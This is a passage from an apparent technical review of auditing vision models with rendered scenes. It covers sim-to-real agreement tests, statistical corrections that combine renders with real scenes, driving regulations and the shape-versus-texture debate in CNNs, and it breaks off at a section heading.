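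A model can have a small $S$ and still rely on the suspect cue. If it recognises cows only by the grass, it may answer almost at random on sand, spreading its errors over many classes. An auditor who can retrain the model can also add images that fill the gap in coverage but keep the suspect correlation. In the shapes task, that would mean showing all 40 orientations while keeping squares on the left. Retraining on these images should make failures from missing coverage rarer without removing the reliance on position.

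A single factor can have both a coverage failure and a shortcut. In that case, Sarkar's rule reports only the coverage failure, on the grounds that coverage should be fixed first. The auditor has to repeat the audit after fixing coverage to find the shortcut.

### What happened after the correction

For the shapes model, Sarkar generated 2,000 images with varied orientations and 500 pairs of images that differed only in horizontal position. One version of the training also included an invariance penalty, which pushes the model to produce the same internal features for both images in a pair. The table compares this targeted data with the same number of images drawn evenly from all the settings. For the scenes model, the score is the average overlap between the predicted and correct outlines, where 1 is a perfect match.

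| Added training data | Shapes, accuracy (%) | Scenes, overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 0.948 |
| Targeted, with penalty | 75.1 | 0.998 |
| Targeted, no penalty | 79.0 | 0.9995 |
| Random | 82.4 | 1.000 |
| Domain randomisation | 85.1 | 1.000 |

Domain randomisation varies the nuisance factors widely in the hope of covering everything. It and plain random sampling both did better than the targeted data. Sarkar calls them "oracle" references because they draw on the full balanced range of images, but anyone whose renderer varies each factor independently can draw on that range without an audit. Both methods sampled from the same distribution, so chance may explain the 2.7-point gap between them and some of their lead over the targeted data.

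One likely reason for the lead is that Sarkar's method fills a coverage gap but takes all the other factors from the original training distribution. The 2,000 images with new orientations would have kept each shape in its usual third of the picture, which reinforced the shortcut. The audit can still help explain a failure, which random data can't do, but these results give no reason to prefer it for choosing training images.

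Sarkar also describes a side effect called "sensitivity transfer". After the correction, the F value rose from 2.2 to 134.5 for camera angle and from 10.3 to 97.6 for light intensity. Sarkar proposes that the penalty stopped the model from using some nuisance cues and freed capacity for others.

But F is a ratio, so it also rises when the unexplained variation shrinks. For two groups of $n$ images whose mean losses differ by $d$, with a spread of $s$ within each group, $F = nd^2/(2s^2)$. Suppose two camera angles have 200 images each, their mean losses differ by 0.010, and the spread is 0.07. F is then about 2. If training cuts the difference to 0.005 and the spread to 0.006, F rises to about 69, even though the effect of the camera has halved.

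Something like this probably happened in the scenes experiment, where the corrected model was nearly perfect and had very little loss left for any factor to influence. Sarkar would need to report the differences in loss themselves to show that sensitivity had moved. F values for the model trained without the penalty would also help, since the penalty might not have caused the change.

### One parameter, several changes in the image

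All of this assumes that each setting changes only the property it is named for. In a third experiment, Sarkar deliberately broke that assumption, using a program that drew coloured shapes in different styles. In a faulty ("entangled") version of the program, the "rough" style also made objects 30% larger and the "sketchy" style made them 21% smaller. With this version, the F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6.

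Sarkar concludes that the audit can detect entanglement, but the comparison required a perfect version of the same program, which an auditor who doubts their generator doesn't have. By itself, an F of 7.1 for style could just mean that rough drawings are harder for the model. The F for shape also fell by 4.1, though nobody had changed how the program handled shape. Measuring the size of the drawn objects at each style setting would be easier and doesn't require a vision model.

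Even when a renderer works correctly, changing one scene parameter can change several features of the image, although the auditor can set each parameter independently. Moving a lamp moves the shadows, changes the shading and makes a rough surface look rougher or smoother. Fei and colleagues note that changing the direction of the light in their simulator significantly affected colours as well as shading. In *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners*, the brightness of eight lighting environments correlated strongly with the shift in scores (0.84), but the environments differed in other ways too, so the researchers did not attribute the shift to brightness.

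The average effect of the lamp's position is still a true causal effect. It is the total of everything the move did to the picture, and it doesn't say which change the model responded to. To find out, an auditor has to intervene again. The simulator that Fei and colleagues used can switch shadows off, so an auditor could move the lamp once with shadows and once without. If the model's answers change only when there are shadows, then the shadows are probably responsible. (A scene without shadows is odd in itself, which is one more possible interaction.)

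In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) went unusually far to isolate one parameter. Each scene had a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moved around them, the renderer adjusted the camera's aim and focal length to keep the spheres' centres on the same two pixels. But the spheres' apparent sizes, their shading, the shadows and the look of the floor still changed.

Ding then asked whether eight vision models had internal features that tracked the viewing direction. A simple decoder could read the direction from any model's features to within about seven degrees at camera positions close to those used to fit the decoder. A decoder given only measurements of the spheres and their shadows had an error of 2.4 degrees at these nearby positions, but 63 degrees at distant ones. For seven of the eight models, the error from decoding their features stayed at about 6 to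 8 degrees at the distant positions. Only the test at distant positions gives evidence that the models' features contain more than those few measurements.

Even this design didn't isolate one cause. With cylinders, and with cubes lined up with the pair of objects, the decoders for both models that Ding examined closely also failed at the distant positions. They may have relied on the visible top of the cylinder or faces of the cube, which also change with camera height. But every distant position in Ding's layout also had an unfamiliar height for its direction, so the data can't separate the effect of distance from that of height.

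### What the model does with the parameter

A model's internal features are a further step away from the scene parameters. In PixArt-α, an image generator, Ding found a pair of directions in feature space that tracked the camera's direction across scenes. Erasing this information at one layer raised the error of a decoder at the next layer from 7 to 37 degrees, so later layers depended on it. When Ding then set the feature to its value for a view turned by 90 or 180 degrees, the generated view turned by at most 7 degrees. The edit instead changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture.

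The scene had a parameter for the camera's direction, and the model had a feature that followed it, but changing the feature did not have the same effect as changing the parameter. The feature was located at the two objects, and Ding argues that the evidence for the viewpoint is also spread over the floor and background. This result comes from one generator and a few very simple scenes. With scanned household objects, Ding found no such shared feature in any of the eight models.

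If turning the camera changes a classifier's answer, auditors can't conclude that the classifier has an internal variable for camera direction. They also can't conclude that a model uses camera direction to decide on its answer just because they can decode the direction from its features.

### Factors that nobody modelled

If a factor missing from the auditor's list varies at random, independently of the factor under test, it only adds noise, and using more images reduces that noise. If the factor stays the same in every render, the result applies to that one value. An effect measured only on white mugs might be larger or smaller on black ones.

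The result can be wrong if the missing factor changes along with the tested one. Leclerc and colleagues lit their objects with the same panoramic photographs that served as backgrounds. This looks realistic, but changing the background also changes the light. The orange's failure in front of the mountain scene might therefore be an interaction between zoom and light. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* avoided this problem by adding the background after lighting and rendering the scene. The backgrounds then no longer matched the light, which made the images slightly less realistic but made it clear which of the two had changed.

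The division into gap types is exhaustive only for factors that the generator lets the auditor vary, as the limitations section of Sarkar's paper makes clear, although Sarkar describes it as exhaustive for every factor. For example, until Leclerc and colleagues wrote a control for liquids, an auditor using 3DB would have blamed the viewpoint for the model's trouble with the mug, no matter how many images they rendered.

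## Do failures found in renders recur in real scenes?

An error rate measured on renders carries over to real scenes only if the model does equally well on renders and photographs. The effect of a factor can carry over even if the model does much worse on renders, as long as it does worse by the same amount at every value of the factor.

### The difference of two differences

Let $m_{ren}(a,u)$ be the model's score on a rendered scene and $m_{real}(a,u)$ its score on a photograph of the same scene. The sim-to-real gap for that scene is $g(a,u) = m_{ren}(a,u) - m_{real}(a,u)$. When the auditor changes the factor from $a_0$ to $a_1$, the rendered effect minus the real effect is

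$$\big[m_{ren}(a_1,u) - m_{ren}(a_0,u)\big] - \big[m_{real}(a_1,u) - m_{real}(a_0,u)\big] = g(a_1,u) - g(a_0,u)$$

If the gap is the same at both values, the right-hand side is zero, however large the gap is. If rendering interacts with the factor, the right-hand side is not zero and the audit reports the wrong effect. Suppose a model has these accuracies on cows (the numbers are invented):

| | Grass | Sand | Effect of sand |
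|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| Renderer A | 75% | 55% | −20 points |
| Renderer B | 85% | 40% | −45 points |

Renderer B comes closer to the photographs on grass, but it more than doubles the effect of sand, perhaps because its sand looks unlike anything in the model's training data. An auditor who checked the renderers only on grass would wrongly choose Renderer B.

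Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the gap can't stay constant when scores are low. ResNet-18 rarely recognised the rendered mug even on plain white, so no change to the scene could lower its accuracy by more than 13.4 points. Ruiz and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting only scenes that a network had first classified correctly, but their measure doesn't remove an interaction.

A direct test needs a rendered counterfactual pair and photographs of the same two scenes. Such tests are rare. Most studies have rebuilt single scenes, which shows whether a particular answer recurs but not whether the same factor caused it in both the render and the photograph. For example, a model that fails on both a rendered and a real cow on sand might also fail on the real cow on grass, so the sand may not have caused the real failure.

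Much of the older work on the sim-to-real gap aimed to overcome it through training. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues proposed domain randomisation, which randomly varies the rendered scenes used to train robots' vision, in the hope that a real scene would look like one more variation. This can teach a model to ignore the gap, but it doesn't measure it for a model that someone else has already trained.

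### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a studio

Leclerc and colleagues tested their renders against a real room for which they had a fairly accurate 3D model. They used physical objects with matching 3D models, some from a standard robotics collection and others they bought and scanned. They then rendered the objects in realistic positions and orientations, ran ResNet-18 on the images, and picked ten scenes per object, five classified correctly and five misclassified.

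To rebuild a scene, they placed the object roughly where the render showed it, then lined it up more precisely with a phone app they had written. They photographed the scene and ran the model on the photo. In 85% of cases, the model was either right on both the render and the photo or wrong on both.

The even split makes this figure easy to interpret. Suppose the model is right on a share $p$ of the photographs, whatever it did on the renders. It then agrees with the correct half of the renders at rate $p$ and with the incorrect half at rate $1-p$, so overall agreement is

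$$\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12$$

If outcomes on renders and photographs were unrelated, agreement would therefore be 50% for any $p$, far below 85%. With scenes chosen at random, agreement could be high even if errors were unrelated. For example, a model that is right on 90% of renders and 90% of photographs would show 82% agreement.

Agreement was higher for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal, than for the hammer and the drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that modelling materials more carefully might help. Metal may be harder to render faithfully in general. It is also likely to interact with lighting and angle, since changing either alters a metal surface more than a matt one.

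The test covered position and orientation in one room, so it supports the earlier results on pose much more than those on backgrounds or on coffee in the mug. Checking the latter two would require photographs taken in other places or of mugs with different liquids. The test also left out objects that have no good 3D model.

### Rebuilding scenes in a car

In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) ran a similar test on current models. The models answer questions about a picture of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt or a baby is on board. A search program varied the driver, the luggage, the child seat and the light, and used the scenes that caused errors to produce new scenes.

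To compare the renders with reality, the researchers used ISU-Flash, the lighter of two BMW prototypes. They drew 53 scenes at random from its passed and failed tests and recreated them in a vehicle, with three people as drivers and a doll as the baby. This took up to six hours. Three annotators judged that each of the 53 photographs showed the same situation as its render. ISU-Flash then processed each image three times, and the researchers kept its most common answer to each question.

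The agreement rate was 89%, slightly higher than in the studio test, but it is weaker evidence. Sorokin and Friedl counted agreement separately for each of 12 features, such as the belt or the suitcase, rather than for whole scenes. They also didn't balance right and wrong answers, and most answers were right. Even in the searches for failures, 38% of the scenes had no wrong answers.

Suppose the system gets 8% of the answers wrong on renders and 8% wrong on photographs. Even if the errors were unrelated, the two sets of answers would agree 85% of the time. With 89% agreement, the system would be wrong on both images for 2.5% of the answers, so only about 31% of the errors found on renders would recur on the photographs. An auditor needs this recurrence rate, which can't be read from the agreement rate alone. Sorokin and Friedl provide more useful data by plotting all four outcomes for every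 answer (both right, both wrong, right only on the render, right only on the photograph).

The mismatches were concentrated in a few places. Only about 2% of the answers about the driver's emotion, gender and phone disagreed. ISU-Flash often had trouble with back-seat luggage partly hidden by the front seats, and with belted drivers in black shirts. Sorokin and Friedl think the rendered black belt blended into the shirt. This interaction is harmful because an audit of seat-belt detection could find a large effect of shirt colour that is much smaller in a real car, where a belt has its own weave and sheen.

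Some of the disagreement may come from variation in the system's answers rather than from rendering. When the researchers repeated identical inputs, the system was consistent a little over 90% of the time, and taking the most common of three answers removes only part of that variation.

They also tried using neural style transfer, which applies the look of one image to another, to make 300 renders look more like the camera's pictures. Agreement rose by 2.6%. They say this is because objects too obscure to detect in the real car also became undetectable in the altered renders, so the gain may have come from making detection harder. Newer image generators produced more photographic pictures but moved the driver's arms or shifted the viewpoint, so the researchers didn't use them.

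### Changing the realism of the renderer

*ENACT* varied the realism of its renders instead of rebuilding scenes, which is slow. In its tasks, a vision-language model sorts shuffled pictures to match a list of a robot's actions, or sorts shuffled actions to match the pictures. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini on 300 questions in each of the four versions described earlier, with standard ray tracing as the default.

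None of the other three versions differed significantly from the default, and the observed changes were small. But each combination of task and sequence length had only 50 questions. If scores vary between questions by about 30 points, the margin of error on a difference between two groups of 50 is about 12 points. The researchers also used an unpaired test, which treats the groups as unrelated. Comparing each question with its counterpart in another version would usually detect smaller differences.

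In the same set-up, GPT-5 mini did significantly worse with much wider fields of view and with a fisheye lens, so realism probably matters less than field of view for these tasks. However, the researchers measured the camera's effect with only one rendering method. Repeating the measurement in all four versions would test whether rendering changes that effect, which comparing average scores can't do.

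*ENACT* also includes 960 questions from real videos of a kitchen, a dinner table and a workspace. The researchers tested the open model InternVL3.5-241B on them and found the same trends as in simulation. The table gives the percentage of neighbouring steps the model put in the right order, for sequences of three and ten frames.

| Task | Images | 3 frames | 10 frames | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
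| Order the pictures | Simulated | 75.8 | 25.2 | 50.6 |
| Order the pictures | Real | 80.0 | 25.7 | 54.3 |
| Order the actions | Simulated | 82.3 | 30.6 | 51.7 |
| Order the actions | Real | 90.0 | 26.9 | 63.1 |

Longer sequences are harder in both simulated and real video, but the drop in score is larger on real video, by 3.7 points for pictures and 11.4 points for actions. Chance could explain both differences, since each real-video score is based on only 60 questions. The real videos also show different scenes from the simulated ones, and their sequences may have been easier or harder.

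### The same answer for a different reason

A model can give the same answer on a render and a photograph while relying on different parts of the picture. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this for three driving models, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines.

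For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The changed pixels form a map of what the output depends on. They made maps for a real street photograph and its synthetic counterpart, averaged both over a coarse grid, and took the mean squared difference between them. To check the method, they planted a known mechanism in a test case, and the maps revealed it even though the outputs matched.

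Similarity between outputs was almost uncorrelated with similarity between maps, with rank correlations of −0.07 for steering, −0.05 for the drivable area and −0.02 for lane lines. The test used 60 pairs from scenes that the image generators had not trained on, with counterparts from ten generators.

This is only weak evidence about good renders. The synthetic images came from diffusion models that followed the layout of a rendered scene, and three of the ten generators produced visibly broken pictures. Even with the basic generator, the drivable areas predicted for the real and synthetic images overlapped by only 38% on average in the main test, so there were few close matches to examine. The maps are also noisy, and noise alone can hide a correlation. For two of the three driving models, two ways of making the maps gave conflicting results about which generators were better.

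The concern is still reasonable, and auditors can address it without maps. Once they have built a real scene, they can often change the suspect cue there too, as Vendrow and colleagues did by photographing real plates with and without food. If removing the food has the same effect in renders and photographs, the model probably uses the same cue in both.

On a public road, an auditor can't easily change the scene. *DrivIng* (2026), a driving dataset, partly addresses this with a digital twin of an 18 km route. Its software replays the recorded traffic in the simulator CARLA, placing a stand-in model at each vehicle's real coordinates. An auditor could compare a camera frame with its render, then change the render. That supplies three of the four images, but not a camera frame of the real street with the same change. The stand-in vehicles may also look different from the originals.

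### Correcting many renders with a few real scenes

If a model's results on renders and real scenes don't match exactly, an auditor can estimate the average difference and correct for it. Suppose a model fails on 30% of 10,000 renders. The auditor picks another 100 scenes at random from the same mix, then renders each one and also builds it. The model fails on 38 of the real scenes and 32 of their renders. In this sample, renders understate the failure rate by 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 36%.

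In symbols, let $r$ be 1 if the model fails on a render and $y$ be 1 if it fails on the real scene. With $N$ renders and $n$ pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - r_i)$$

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use this method to test robots and call the second term the "rectifier". As *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is, because the rectifier absorbs the discrepancy. A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise instead. The variance is

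$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-r)}{n}$$

Adding more renders shrinks only the first part of the uncertainty, which is already tiny with 10,000 renders. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs, and it depends on how often the real and rendered outcomes in a pair differ. Both rows below have 38 real failures and 32 rendered ones, so both give an estimate of 36%.

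| The 100 pairs | Both fail | Only the real scene fails | Only the render fails | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 28 | 10 | 4 | ±7.3 points |
| Unrelated | 12 | 26 | 20 | ±13.3 points |

The 100 real scenes alone would give an estimate of 38%, with a margin of ±9.5 points. Adding the renders improves this estimate if their failures track the real ones and makes it worse if they don't. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by multiplying the simulated results by a weight that shrinks towards zero as their correlation with the real results falls.

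In experiments, the benefit also depended on how well simulated scores correlated with real ones. Badithela and colleagues tested robot-control models on picking up objects, with 60 paired trials. The method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than 25% when the correlation was 0.72, by more than 20% when it was 0.59, and not at all when it was −0.05. Luo and colleagues had 138 paired recordings of a car at intersections and 75 on curved roads. Their simulator reconstructed the recorded drives, so correlations were above 0.9, and the correction cut the variance by 69.5% to 82.9%. The correction made almost no difference for a four-legged robot, where the correlation was 0.07.

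All of this assumes that the paired scenes and the additional renders are random draws from one mix of scenes. Luo and colleagues warn that real driving data often over-represents interesting or dangerous situations. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet the assumption either. Their paired trials used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulations used objects from a separate 3D library, which they filtered to resemble the real ones. Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure applies only to the auditor's mix of scenes. (*X4Val* (2026) extends the correction to data without strict pairs by training a network to predict the real results.)

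Auditors can still choose scenes by their rendered outcome, as Leclerc and colleagues did, if they sample at random from both the rendered failures and the rendered successes, then weight each group by its share of all renders. Suppose the model fails on 30% of renders, and its results on the render and the real scene match 85% of the time in both groups. The real failure rate is then $0.30 \times 0.85 + 0.70 \times 0.15 = 0.36$. Of those real failures, 29% would come from scenes the model got right when rendered, which an auditor who rebuilds only the rendered failures would never find.

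The method can also estimate the effect of a factor. The auditor builds each real scene twice, once with each value of the factor, then replaces $r$ with the change in the rendered outcome and $y$ with the change in the real outcome. The rectifier is then the real effect minus the rendered effect, averaged over the sampled scenes. This is the difference of differences with its sign reversed, so the auditor measures the interaction and corrects for it in one step.

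### What regulators require

Rules for automated driving limit how much simulated tests can count as evidence. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers must also test in simulation, on tracks and in real-world trials, so simulation can't replace the other two.

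A proposed amendment from the same month, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has a section on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains. Stating the scope is important because a simulator can be accurate for one purpose and poor for another. For example, it might predict braking distances well but draw wet asphalt in a way that confuses a camera system.

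The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor vehicles after deployment and report on their performance. Engineers could replay the failures they find to see whether their simulator reproduces them. They could not use those failures alone as the paired scenes in the correction above, because it also needs scenes in which the real system did not fail.

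## Texture or shape: what the experiments show and what rendering can add

Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether vision models recognise objects mainly by shape or by texture (surface patterns such as fur, scales or wood grain). The dispute is largely about measurement, because two kinds of test have produced different results. In a cue-conflict test, each image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, and the class the model picks shows which cue it relied on. In a cue-suppression test, researchers weaken one cue and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. Most of these studies altered 2D images. A renderer can change an object's surface while keeping its shape the same, which avoids some of the problems behind the dispute.

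### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first removed texture by turning pictures of objects into black silhouettes and line drawings. CNNs recognised these much less often than people did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar rather than because texture was missing.

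To keep the images closer to photographs, they used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the local patterns of another. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, they made 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. The pictures came from 16 categories, and all four networks in the test had classified every source picture correctly. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then picked a category. The shape bias is

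$$B = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape class and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the texture class. Answers that match neither don't count. The shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the training images were responsible. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Its top five labels included the right one for 82.6% of ordinary photographs. When a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs was tested on the repainted images, the figure was only 16.4%.

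Another network, BagNet-9, could only use patches nine pixels wide. It scored 70.0% on the same measure when trained and tested on photographs, but 10.0% when trained and tested on repainted images. Tiny patches are therefore enough to label many ImageNet photographs, so training on them does little to make a network learn an object's overall form.

### Ordinary training choices matter too

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that random cropping is one cause of texture bias. Developers usually train networks on random crops of photographs, some covering only 8% of the picture. These crops often cut off an object's outline but keep its texture. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

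Hermann and colleagues then kept random crops but added other changes to the training images, one after another:

| ResNet-50 training | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Also larger crops | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Also more frequent changes and longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

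The final network classified by shape most of the time without seeing any repainted images, though it lost 5.5 points of accuracy on photographs. In a separate experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so CNNs can learn shape when the task rewards it.

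More recent work also changes the bias through training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses a training regime modelled on how human vision develops. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training of a vision encoder.

### Objections to the cue-conflict images

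*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the original experiment. First, the transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of shape. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used pictures of many copies of the object, so the "texture" of a bottle could contain whole bottles. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives the texture class more of the image. Third, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

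Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence for the second objection in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They removed the background texture from the cue-conflict images and retested 86 models. Shape bias, measured with a version of the score that adjusts for accuracy, rose substantially across a broad range of them. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as the gain from training on repainted images, although the networks themselves had not changed. No comparable test shows how much the icons affected people's answers.

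Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the cues are hard to recognise. They asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in cue-conflict images. People's agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some images also contain far more of one cue than the other, such as one in which elephant texture hides the shape of a keyboard.

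The measured shape bias also depends on the list of permitted answers. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose any ImageNet class, they named the shape class in 4% of images and the texture class in 21%. With a preselected list of classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages correspond to shape biases of 16% and 40% for the same networks and images.

Kim and colleagues also object to reporting only a ratio. A model that gives the shape class for 8% of images and the texture class for 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. The ratio can therefore rise because a model has become worse at using texture. For example, when they reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets, which damages the networks' internal features, accuracy on photographs fell while shape bias rose.

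This objection applies less to the networks of Hermann and colleagues, whose shape answers more than tripled. Their shape bias reached 62.2% because shape answers rose and texture answers fell. The rise alone would have brought it to 44%, and the fall alone to 33%.

As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built *REFINED-BIAS*, which presents each cue separately. It has 6,000 images from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. For each cue, a model's sensitivity is

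$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the correct label in the model's ranking of all the classes. A first place scores 1 and a second place scores one half. Dividing texture sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities gives a standard ResNet-50 a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images.

The new images are clearer, but the cues no longer compete, and the shapes and textures come from different classes. ResNet-50's nearly even score could partly reflect how hard the chosen clocks and strawberries are to recognize. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether a single model relies more on texture.

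### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppress cues in ordinary photographs instead of putting them in conflict. They used 800 images from 16 categories, mostly images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while preserving strong edges, and global shape by cutting each image into nine squares and shuffling them. Shuffling 36 smaller squares also broke up the object's parts, which they call local shape. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names.

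The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each model kept. The second ResNet-50 has the same design as the first but was trained with a more modern procedure.

| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
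| ViT | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| CLIP ViT | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when images were cut into 36 squares and shuffled. Each square keeps its texture, so a model that relied only on texture should have kept most of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture, and that better training reduces their reliance on local shape. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, comes closest to people.

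Some of the disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is about definitions. Burgert and colleagues count an eye or part of a wheel rim as local shape, but style transfer can carry such pieces over as part of the "texture". A network that relies on these pieces looks texture-biased in Geirhos and colleagues' test and shape-reliant in Burgert and colleagues' test. In both sets of results, the standard ResNet-50 makes little use of an object's overall form.

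Suppression has a problem of its own, which is that the two treatments may not be equally severe. Burgert and colleagues checked them with image measurements on which an unaltered picture scores 1. A nearly identical smoothing filter left the texture score at 0.52, while shuffling 36 squares left the shape score at 0.18. People also lost much more accuracy from the shuffling than from the filter. Measured against people's losses, the standard ResNet-50 looks more unusual in its use of texture. It lost about ten times as much accuracy as people did when texture was weaker, but only about three times as much when local shape was. (The first ratio is imprecise because people lost only about two points.)

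Whether reliance on texture is a fault also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that suppressing texture hurt networks trained on satellite images more than networks from any other domain they tested. Fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline, so texture there is a legitimate cue rather than a shortcut.

### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of suppression on one scale. They described each image with wavelets, which record the strength of patterns of different sizes in different parts of the picture. In this description, they found the directions that best separate the 16 categories of unaltered photographs. They then divided the spread between categories by the spread within them to get a separability score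 $J$, and defined the damage from a treatment as

$$SDI = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If blurring the photographs lowers $J$ from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of a blur, which suppresses texture, and of a smooth warping, which suppresses shape. When the two did about equal damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. By this measure, they rely more on texture than on shape.

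This result reverses the earlier one, but the matching may not be the reason. Jiang and colleagues also changed the treatments, replacing the edge-preserving filter with a plain blur and the shuffling with warping. In a pilot test before any matching, with each treatment at one fixed setting, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. Blur also softens outlines, so some of the loss under "texture suppression" may come from damage to shape cues.

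The damage scale is also questionable because it depends on a particular set of handcrafted features, and wavelets may miss information that a neural network or a person would use. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the reference space to the same 800 photographs that they later altered, using up to 512 components. With so many components, some of the separation between categories may be specific to those photographs. Matching the treatments by how much accuracy people lose would avoid both problems.

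A position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) goes further, attributing texture bias to the architecture. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) trained small networks to tell striped squares from dotted circles, a task they could solve using either cue. When Kayyam swapped the patterns, the networks classified the images by texture rather than shape. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests agreed. Kayyam argues in the published abstract, *Position*, that apparent shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments.

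The experiment shows that these networks learn texture first when both cues are equally predictive. It is weaker evidence about the role of convolution, because the same pattern appeared in a vision transformer and in a simple network with no convolution. The texture-only images were also textured from edge to edge, which may have strengthened the texture cue, as textured backgrounds did in the original experiment. In response to results like those of Hermann and colleagues, Kayyam argues that altering the training data changes a network's behaviour but not its underlying mechanism. Testing this would require retrained networks and a kind of cue conflict that their training did not cover.

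### How both results can be true

Jiang and colleagues point out that a model's preference when shape and texture conflict is different from its reliance on each cue in ordinary images. Suppose a model adds up the evidence for each class. In a photograph, shape contributes $s$ to the correct class, texture contributes $t$, and the strongest wrong class has total evidence $r$. The model is right when $s + t > r$.

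With $s = 3$, $t = 4$ and $r = 2$, the model is still right if either cue disappears, since 3 and 4 are both greater than 2. But if the cues point to different classes, texture determines the answer because it has more weight. This model has a shape bias of zero in conflict tests and loses no accuracy when texture is missing.

A model can even need shape in photographs and still follow texture when the two cues conflict. With $s = 3$, $t = 2$ and $r = 2.5$, it needs shape but not texture. Suppose that style transfer also covers the background with the other class's texture, doubling texture's contribution to 4. This exceeds shape's contribution of 3, so the model follows texture in the test. The standard ResNet-50 may behave somewhat like this.

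Reliance is the better guide to how a model will perform when fog or a dirty lens hides surface detail. Preference matters more when an object has a misleading surface, such as a van covered in a photograph of a forest.

### Large transformers and vision-language models

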